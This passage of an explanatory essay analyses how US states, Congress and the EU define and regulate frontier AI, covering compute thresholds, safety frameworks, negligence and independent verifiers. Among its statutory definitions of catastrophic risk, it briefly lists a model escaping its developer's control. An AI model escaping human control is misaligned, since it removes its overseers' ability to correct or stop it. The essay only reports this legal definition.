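# Responsible AI in law, and how to regulate frontier AI without over-regulating everyone else

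## What "responsible AI" and "frontier AI" mean, and the problem a law has to solve

"Responsible AI" is the claim that whoever builds or uses an AI system has taken due care over the harm it may do. The phrase has no single legal definition. "Frontier AI" loosely means the most capable current general-purpose models, which only a few companies have the money and computers to train. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that place safety duties on those companies. Congress is working on its own bills, and the European Union had already passed broader legislation. The people drafting these laws face the practical difficulty of binding the few developers whose models could do very large harm without imposing the same duties on thousands of firms whose models almost certainly could not.

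### From principles to statutes

The phrase "responsible AI" came into use outside the law. In the late 2010s Google, Microsoft and other technology companies published principles for their own AI work, and in 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set for governments. The lists overlap heavily, and the principles they share include fairness, safety, transparency and accountability. Fairness means, for example, that a lending model should not turn applicants down because of their race. Safety means that a system should not injure the people who rely on it. Transparency means that people can find out that they are dealing with a machine and roughly how it works, and accountability means that an identifiable person is responsible when it goes wrong. The principles were mostly promises, and the companies that made them also judged whether they had kept them.

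The promises became more specific once attention turned to frontier models. In May 2024 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, one of nine frameworks that the Washington think tank CSIS compares in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Several developers also published their own frameworks for managing severe risks. Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes this voluntary practice compulsory. In the Act's opening findings, legislators note that the major developers already publish such frameworks, but complain that not every developer gives the public consistent and sufficient information.

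The Act has sixteen definitions, but it does not define "responsible", the first word of its title. The nearest thing is in the findings, which mention "careful diligence and reasonable precaution" and developers "taking due care". Findings explain why a legislature acted. A company breaks the law by breaching the sections that follow, which require it to publish a safety framework and keep to it, make no misleading statements about risk, and report serious incidents. Where those sections use "responsible", the word has its everyday sense, as when each large developer must name a contact person responsible for receiving inquiries.

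The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, passed in 2025, uses the same word for something else. Courts are to read the Act broadly to advance "the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence systems", but it also leaves "responsible" undefined. Several of its main bans require intent. For example, nobody may build or deploy a system in a manner that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact on a protected group is not enough by itself to prove that intent. A developer who was merely careless would not breach those bans, though most people would call carelessness irresponsible.

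California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, doesn't have "responsible" in its title, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds its scope and core requirements largely identical to those of New York's law, with differences in matters such as reporting deadlines, penalties and whistleblower protection. New York's law has less in common with Texas's, although both have "responsible" in their titles. Finding out what responsible AI requires in a given state therefore means reading the law's definitions and duties rather than relying on its title.

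The version of the New York bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to the ordinary meaning. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Her accompanying memorandum, quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The quoted sentence does not single out the ban, but a word like "unreasonable" invites that objection. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level.

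### The terms the laws run on

Lawyers call a command like that ban a *standard*: its content gets settled when somebody applies it, as with "drive with reasonable care". A *rule* has its content fixed in advance, as a speed limit does. The duty in the RAISE Act to report a critical safety incident within seventy-two hours is mostly a rule, since anyone with a clock can check it, although the clock may start when the developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, and that part is a standard. (Engineers use "standard" in another sense, for published technical specifications such as ISO/IEC 42001, a document on managing AI within an organisation.)

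A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The model behind a general chatbot, which can draft a letter and debug a program, meets all three criteria, but a model that only analyzes chest X-rays does not.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed, and the two terms are often confused in policy documents.) Ten thousand chips, each running nonstop at 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations.

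That figure matters because the state laws define a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This legal meaning can differ from the ordinary one. A model that passed the threshold in 2025 will still be a frontier model in law after newer models have far surpassed it, while an efficiently trained model that stays below the threshold is not one, however capable it is.

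The *developer* of a system builds it, and the *deployer* puts it to use. If a software firm trains a program to sort job applications and a supermarket chain uses it to hire, the firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. The RAISE Act, however, uses "deploy" to mean making a frontier model available to a third party. Under that Act, a company that opens its own chatbot to the public is deploying it, and a supermarket that only subscribes has no duties. CSIS notes that New York and California both put obligations only on model developers, whereas an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have covered auditors and companies that rent out computing power.

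### Telling the few from the many

The American frontier laws target *catastrophic risk*. New York defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The EU's corresponding term, *systemic risk*, is broader. CSIS reads the European rules as also covering large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm.

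Very few firms could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the American list. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the main House bill, told Ripon Advance in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The others include firms that build products on another company's model, firms that adjust a model for a trade such as law or medicine, university groups and start-ups that train small models from scratch, and a great many businesses that only buy software. According to an explainer in the National Law Review, buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself bring a business under New York's developer requirements.

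Officials cannot measure a model's danger directly, or at least not well enough to tell a company in advance whether a law on "dangerous models" would cover it. Legislatures therefore use a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for what they care about. A minimum driving age, for example, is a proxy for maturity. Frontier laws use training compute as a proxy for danger, and often add the developer's revenue or spending to separate large companies from small ones.

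Proxies fail in two ways. A definition is *over-inclusive* when it covers harmless cases, such as a very large model that exceeds a compute threshold but can do nothing dangerous. It is *under-inclusive* when it misses harmful ones, such as a small model that falls below the threshold but could help someone make a pathogen because it was trained, with little compute, on the right biological data. Moving the threshold usually trades one error for the other, because lowering it covers more harmless developers and raising it may exclude more dangerous ones.

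The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Franklin co-sponsors, would require a Commerce Department official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude the rest. The bill states the aim well but gives the official no test for identifying those developers. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. The European approach combines a lower threshold with a power to designate particular smaller models as posing systemic risk, so regulators can add models that the threshold misses. This leaves companies below the threshold less certain about whether the rules will apply to them.

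### The laws so far

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came first. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills back to it. The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener with a much-disputed requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and commissioned a report on frontier policy. Wiener returned with the lighter SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025) and which took effect on 1 January 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois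 followed in 2026 with SB 315, which makes outside evaluation compulsory where California and New York leave it optional. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026 and then divided it up. Its provisions on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would give AI firms a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Senate bill.

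According to CSIS, the heaviest state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. This may show legislators learning what works, or it may show how far the industry will let them go, and CSIS itself names feedback from AI companies as one influence on state bills. The record of which bills passed is consistent with both readings, and it is weak evidence of whether the duties that became law are enough to prevent a catastrophe.

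Both the June draft and the Senate negotiators' text included *preemption*, the overriding of state law by federal law. After Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, Trahan began to rework the FRONTIER Act to override only less stringent state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Since a Republican president would still have to sign any bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), calls the scope and timing of a federal law uncertain.

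### What each camp fears

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, worries about too much AI regulation, and especially about inconsistent state laws. At a Washington panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he argued that states could each define AI products differently, that the cost of complying with inconsistent laws falls hardest on smaller businesses, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. CCIA also estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this figure deserves little weight because it rests on the association's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI and how productive it would make them (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech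 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The argument about small firms is stronger, but it applies more to broad state AI laws than to frontier statutes, which seldom affect small firms. Schruers's example of conflicting requirements came from online age verification. His concern about definitions is still relevant to frontier laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because each state could define frontier AI differently.

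Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who sat on the same panel, worries about too little regulation. He objected to a proposed three-year preemption of state laws because states could not respond to new risks as the technology changed. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety for the states, so his objection is partly about who regulates. Others who worry about too little regulation object to what the proposed rules contain. When Obernolte and Trahan published their June draft, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's view that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

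The two camps agree more about the duties than their dispute over preemption suggests. Keith's panellists all agreed that AI needs more oversight, and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The camps disagree more about whether over-regulating or under-regulating would be worse. A single definition can do both, since a compute threshold may cover a developer whose large model is harmless but miss one whose small model is harmful.

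## Turning "responsible" into a duty that can be enforced

A court cannot enforce the word "responsible" until someone defines it, and legislatures have tried five ways of doing so. They can leave the definition to judges and juries under negligence law, refer to an outside body's technical standard, hold the developer to a safety plan it wrote itself, require a model's benefits to outweigh its risks, or give weight to a private assessor's certificate. The choice determines who decides how much care is enough, and affects whether a developer can know it has met that level before releasing a model and what its accusers must prove afterwards.

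### Reasonable care

The law of negligence already applies to AI developers, with or without an AI statute. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause by a "want of ordinary care or skill". *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on certifying AI models, gives two reasons for such a rule: injured people can recover their losses, and the prospect of paying makes everyone else more careful.

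Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that, more likely than not, the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable developer would, and caused their injury as a result. Choi (2024) stresses in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that carelessness alone isn't enough. A driver who runs a red light and hits nothing may get a ticket, but nobody can sue them for negligence. Bodily harm and property damage count as injuries, but courts often dismiss claims for lost profits alone.

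The duty is seldom disputed, because a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, but causation is harder to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that releases a model without checking how criminals might use it. A criminal then uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The company will argue that the criminal caused the damage. Courts tend to accept that argument if the misuse was unforeseeable, but many AI companies have publicly acknowledged that serious misuse is possible, which makes it harder for them to call it unforeseeable. States may still differ on this, as they have over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings.

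A jury usually decides whether the developer took enough care by comparing it with a reasonable developer, so inexperience is no excuse. If the developer broke a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness (called *negligence per se* when conclusive). Departing from industry custom also counts heavily against a defendant. Following custom helps but does not settle the matter, because a whole industry can be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, which would have warned the crews, even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

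The judge who wrote that opinion, Learned Hand, later gave the best-known account of how much care is reasonable. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent when

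B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so in practice P stands for the reduction in probability. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $2 billion loss from 0.5% to 0.1%. It would lower the expected loss from $10 million to $2 million. That $8 million reduction is more than the safeguard costs, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

Whether leaving out the safeguard is reasonable depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. If that probability is 0.2% without the safeguard, and the safeguard's cost and four-fifths reduction in risk stay the same, it prevents only $3.2 million in expected harm, so leaving it out is reasonable. At 5%, it prevents $80 million. The safeguard becomes worth its cost at about 0.31%. A developer would need nearly a thousand comparable releases without a catastrophe to show from experience alone,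 with the usual 95% confidence, that the probability is below that figure, and no company has released nearly that many frontier models. Testing helps only to a limited extent, because it can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack but not how many people will try one or how many of them will succeed.

Judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done, so a case can go ahead without these numbers. But the developer learns what the law required only after the harm, from a jury that has heard both sides' experts. Most cases settle before a verdict, so other developers have no ruling to learn from. Choi suggests judging AI developers as courts judge doctors, by the established practice of their profession, because the field has not yet agreed on what is reasonable. That would make the duty more predictable, but it would also let the companies set their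 own standard as long as they all followed the same practices.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that damages cannot deter a firm from risking a loss greater than everything it owns. In the example above, a developer worth $500 million would lose at most $500 million in court. The $5 million safeguard would therefore save it only $2 million in expected damages, so the developer would make more money by leaving the safeguard out. They conclude that negligence law can supplement regulation of frontier AI but cannot replace it.

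Two state legislatures have passed AI bills with a duty of reasonable care, but neither duty took effect, so no court has had to decide what it meant. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In 2024, Colorado enacted a duty of care for developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The duty was due to start on 30 June 2026, but the state repealed the Act that May after criticism from both the federal government and Colorado's own governor, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

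### A published technical standard

To give developers earlier notice, a legislature can refer to an existing document. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants would name the people accountable for the software's risks (govern), work out who uses it and whom it could harm (map), test whether it rejects, say, older applicants more often (measure), and decide which problems to fix and in what order (manage).

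ISO/IEC 42001, an international technical standard from the same year, sets requirements on similar topics. To comply, a firm must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and the effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An outside auditor can then certify that the firm meets the requirements. The certificate covers the firm's management system and does not establish that any particular model is safe.

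Neither document sets a limit on acceptable risk. As Choi notes, the NIST framework leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". A company could therefore follow every step, record a serious danger, and decide to accept it.

Two states nevertheless tied these documents to a *safe harbour*, a provision that protects a firm from liability if it meets certain conditions. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a company can escape liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's companion guide for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 Act had a similar defence for firms that found and corrected their own violations while following the NIST framework,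 ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

Colorado has repealed the defence along with the duty it qualified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights, and will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Compliance guides that still tell firms to follow NIST for protection under Colorado's 2024 Act are out of date.

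The Texas safe harbour survives, but it is narrower than it seems. It protects against claims under the Texas Act itself, whose main bans already require intent, and an internal review will rarely reveal that a company intended to discriminate. The provision doesn't stop an injured person from suing for negligence. A court might then treat compliance with NIST as persuasive evidence of care, but not as proof.

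Technology companies like this approach. TechNet, a trade group, urged California to build on established standards bodies such as ISO instead of creating new institutions. A developer can read the document in advance, and disputes about compliance depend mostly on the developer's records. But the legislature gives up control of the content. Because the Texas provision refers to the latest version of NIST's document, NIST can change what protects a company in Texas without a vote by the state legislature. The phrase "substantially complies" also leaves courts to decide how many steps a company can omit.

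SB 53 uses technical standards more loosely. It requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but it does not require them to adopt any particular standard.

### A framework the developer writes itself

SB 53 centres on that framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) summarises the law as requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. The company describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and the state can then hold the company to that description.

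The developer knows what the law requires of it because it wrote most of the requirements. Proving a breach is also simpler than in a negligence case. If a developer promises in its framework that two outside teams will test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, and the records show that only one did, the state has a case without having to prove that the model was dangerous or wait until somebody gets hurt.

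Frameworks that developers write themselves suit a technology that changes quickly. A company that discovers a new way around its safeguards can revise its tests within days, while a legislature may need a year to amend a statute and might not understand the problem as well. Developers have far more engineers, test results and access to unreleased models than regulators do.

A company that writes its own safety commitments can also weaken them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the voluntary frameworks that preceded the statutes. The policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer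 pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Reasonable arguments support the change. A company that stops alone may lose its place to less careful rivals, and a law that made every promise permanent would encourage companies to promise very little. Still, Anthropic withdrew the pledge as it applied to a close race, when outsiders would probably have valued it most.

Statutes put few limits on this kind of rewriting. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days of the change. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would impose much the same rule. Neither requires an official to approve the change or find the justification convincing. A company could therefore delete a safeguard from its framework, release a model without it the next day, and explain the change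 weeks later. Bad publicity, and perhaps the fear of having the deleted promise read out in a negligence trial, may discourage this more than the disclosure rule does.

SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. This rewards vagueness, because a company that promises "appropriate testing" is much harder to catch in a breach than one that promises testing by two outside teams. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having an official in the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Depending on how demanding those requirements are, they could prevent developers from promising less than a certain level of safety.

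### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act also sets a substantive standard that the developer does not write. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

This resembles the Hand formula, but the Hand formula compares the cost of one more precaution with the harm it would have prevented, while the FRONTIER Act weighs the benefits and risks of the model as a whole. Suppose the model in the $5 million safeguard example has anticipated benefits of $3 billion. Without the safeguard the expected loss is $10 million, so the benefits are 300 times the risk and the model passes easily. On a simple count of dollars, it would pass even if the $2 billion loss were certain. A developer can therefore pass the test while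 leaving out a precaution that any reasonable company would have taken.

Weighing a model's benefits against its risks can also be a stricter test than negligence. If a model offers modest benefits and a small but irreducible chance of a pandemic, its developer might take every available precaution and still fail the test.

Much depends on how people count benefits and risks, but the definition does not specify whose benefits matter, whether a company's profits are among them, or how to weigh faster drug discovery against a chance of mass death. The benefits of a popular model are also much easier to estimate than the probability of a catastrophe. Developers supply much of the information, and they gain when the benefits look large and a catastrophe looks unlikely.

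The bill gives the weighing to *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private assessors that the Commerce Department would license. An applicant for a licence must submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and the department must find every element of the plan adequate. In practice, the IVOs' plans would determine much of what counts as "acceptable". The largest developers would have to hire an IVO, which would report to the company and the department at least every six months. If new information made an earlier favourable finding invalid, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. A developer would therefore learn before any disaster whether its IVO thought it met the standard, though that finding could change.

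The bill sets no separate fine for failing the balance. A developer faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it does not hire an IVO, refuses access or fails to file its responses. When an IVO recommends a correction, the developer has fourteen days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill does not penalise a developer whose response is inadequate, but it directs the department to write regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those could close much of the gap.

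The stronger power is an emergency order suspending or restricting a model, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. To issue a final order, the Secretary of Commerce must find an *imminent* catastrophic risk, which is a different finding from an unfavourable balance. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has championed the IVO idea, praised the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The criticism is fair, because under the current bill a model could fail the test for months without giving the government a clear ground to act.

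### A certificate from a private body

Fathom had earlier sponsored a bolder version of the idea in California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. Its supporters, who included academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to keep up. They said independent experts could set demanding standards and revise them as the technology changed, and companies would volunteer for assessment if it gave them some protection in court. The dispute over the bill was largely about how much protection companies should get.

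In the March 2025 version of *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025), the protection was nearly complete. The attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", an earlier name for IVOs. If one of them had certified a model or application by the time it injured somebody, the defendant had an affirmative defence, which defeated the claim even if the defendant had been careless. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

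The California Senate Judiciary Committee criticized the bill with an example. A company buys a certified application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not hold either the company or the developer liable. Deployers would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, since their conduct could not count as intentional if they did not know about them. The committee noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier, and it feared that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards.

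McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a *rebuttable presumption*. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had exercised due care until somebody produced admissible evidence to the contrary. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this version of the bill. The concession was larger than it looks, because a person suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness. A presumption that gives way to such evidence adds little to a developer's protection, except perhaps by influencing a jury or settlement talks.

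Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators then removed the presumption too and proposed a state commission to designate the assessors. By the summer of 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission was to publish minimum standards for complying with state law and "advanced" standards for companies that wanted to do more than the law required. Legislators later removed the commission and both sets of standards.

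Governor Newsom signed the pared-down bill on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. A company may pay the IVO that assesses it, but the payment may not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability.

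That is very close to how the bill's opponents described existing law. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people injured by companies, had told the Judiciary Committee that a defendant could always argue that it took due care because it met a good outside standard, and that courts were well able to judge that argument. The signed Act makes clear that an audit counts as evidence, and over time it may produce better-qualified auditors. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. But a certificate does not give a developer legal certainty in California. It is even a little unclear which audits count, because the final Act refers to "a standard identified under this chapter" although the legislature had removed the body that was to write the standards.

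Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire an IVO, but a favourable report would not protect them from lawsuits. The IVO would have immunity if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, unless someone proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. Fathom wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", and under this bill they would be accountable mainly through the risk of losing their licences. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed the balance, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. An IVO would therefore have good reason to record every problem it finds, but less reason to insist that the developer fix them.

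### One developer under all five

Suppose a company called Larkfield is large enough to come under every duty described above. Its tests show that its new model can help an attacker damage a power grid's control systems. A $5 million filter would cut the chance of a $2 billion loss from 0.5% to 0.1%. Larkfield has promised the filter in its published framework, but a competitor is about to release a similar model, so Larkfield deletes the promise. Two days later it releases its model without the filter, and it publishes a justification within the month. Larkfield follows the NIST framework and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A private assessor recommended the filter but certified the model without it. Four months later, a criminal uses the model to wreck $2 billion of grid equipment.

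In a negligence case, the owners of the equipment would have strong evidence: Larkfield's own tests, the deleted promise and the assessor's recommendation. The filter cost $5 million and would have prevented $8 million in expected harm. Larkfield would argue that the criminal might have succeeded anyway, but by its own figures the filter would have stopped four in five such attacks. The owners would only have to show that it would more likely than not have stopped this one. They would probably win if the jury accepted the figures, but the verdict would come years after the release.

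Larkfield has not clearly departed from either technical standard, because it identified the risk, measured it, recorded a decision and had managers review it. The Texas safe harbour would make no difference. Nothing suggests that Larkfield intended any harm that the Texas Act bans, and the safe harbour would not protect it from claims by the equipment owners. Colorado's new law would not apply because it concerns decisions about consumers.

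Larkfield changed its framework before releasing the model, so on these facts it followed the framework in force on the day of release. If it had released the model first, it would have broken SB 53, and the state could have proved this from two dates and a deleted paragraph. Larkfield's actual conduct would not have broken the FRONTIER Act either, unless the Commerce Department's minimum requirements had made the filter compulsory.

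If the model's anticipated benefits were $3 billion, Larkfield would also pass the FRONTIER Act's balancing test, with or without the filter. The IVO could still recommend the filter as an improvement. Larkfield would have to hire the IVO, open its records and answer any recommendations on time, but it could refuse to add the filter without being fined, unless new regulations required it.

The effect of the private certificate depends on the version of SB 813. Under the March 2025 bill, it would have defeated the owners' claim, since Larkfield was careless but did not intend the attack. Under the version with a rebuttable presumption, the owners could have used Larkfield's own test results to rebut it. Under the Act as signed, the jury would hear that an independent body had assessed the model if that body had followed a standard identified under the Act, and Larkfield's lawyers would use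 the assessment in its defense. The jury would also hear that the same body had recommended the filter.

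## Choosing how precise a definition should be

The hypothetical company Larkfield could look up in SB 53 exactly how many days it had to publish its changed framework, but it had to guess whether a jury would think a $5 million filter worth having. Throughout a law, legislators choose between exact requirements and standards that leave room for judgment. The choice matters most in the definitions, because they determine who has to obey the rest of the law.

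### What precision means

Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), splits precision into three qualities. A rule is *transparent* when its words have a settled meaning among the people it addresses, *accessible* when those people can apply it without much trouble, and *congruent* when it produces the results its author wanted. (Transparency in this sense has nothing to do with the disclosure duties that AI laws call by the same name.)

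His example is the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose a regulator wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. One possible rule bars anyone from flying after their sixtieth birthday. Another bars any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". A third uses tables to disqualify pilots with certain combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors.

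The birthday rule is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds some safe pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. "Unreasonable risk" sounds close to what the regulator wants, but different examiners will interpret it differently. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be a lot of work for everyone who has to use them. Adding exemptions to the birthday rule doesn't help much. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" sixty-year-olds is vague, and an exemption for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in forty minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

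Diver also describes a way to measure the three qualities. The regulator asks a sample of the rule's audience to apply the rule to hypothetical cases. The share of answers that match the regulator's own indicates congruence, the agreement among respondents indicates transparency, and the time they take indicates accessibility. He thought the exercise expensive and the results only approximate. But a legislature could learn a good deal about a definition of "frontier model" by asking twenty engineers and lawyers to spend an afternoon applying it to a dozen borderline models.

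Diver recommends estimating the drawbacks of each possible wording and choosing the one with the greatest net benefit. The drawbacks include evasion, cases wrongly covered or missed, and the work of writing and applying the rule. The best choice varies from rule to rule. Agencies with crowded dockets tend to use bright-line rules, while lawmakers who consider a wrong classification especially harmful, as in death penalty cases, accept more flexible or complex tests.

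He adds that groups of lawmakers also tend towards vague wording because they can agree on it. Two senators who disagree about which safety tests to require can both vote for "appropriate" testing. A vague term in a statute may therefore reflect a failure to agree rather than a judgment that it would work better than a precise one.

### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out in advance what conduct to allow. Standards cost more to use, because people have to predict what will be allowed before they act, and a judge has to decide afterward whether it was. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

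It follows that rules pay when the same question comes up often. If writing the rule costs an extra F, and each use of the rule saves s compared with using a standard, then over n uses the rule is worth writing when

n × s > F

By this reasoning, frontier AI seems poorly suited to detailed rules because so few companies are involved. Suppose turning "test adequately for biological risks" into a detailed protocol would cost $3 million in expert time and hearings, and would save developers $100,000 in legal and technical advice per model release. The savings would cover the cost after 30 releases. Six developers that each release two models a year would take two and a half years to reach that number, and by then the protocol would probably be out of date.

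The calculation is different for the definition that decides who is covered, because only six companies have to test their models but thousands have to find out whether the law applies to them. If 5,000 firms each spend $10,000 on a lawyer's opinion about whether their software counts as "dangerous AI", they will have spent $50 million without making any model safer. A numerical threshold would let nearly all of them answer the question in minutes. So when only a handful of firms are regulated, Kaplow's argument supports an exact test of who is covered and looser wording for at least some of their duties.

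The possible harm in each case matters as well as the number of cases. A standard's content is settled only after somebody has acted, and in this field the act might be a release that kills people. The harm from one badly judged release could far outweigh everything a rule would save in legal advice, which is a reason to settle some questions in advance even if they arise only a few times. But this helps only if lawmakers already know the right answer, and they often don't know how to test a new kind of model.

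### The price of each kind of error

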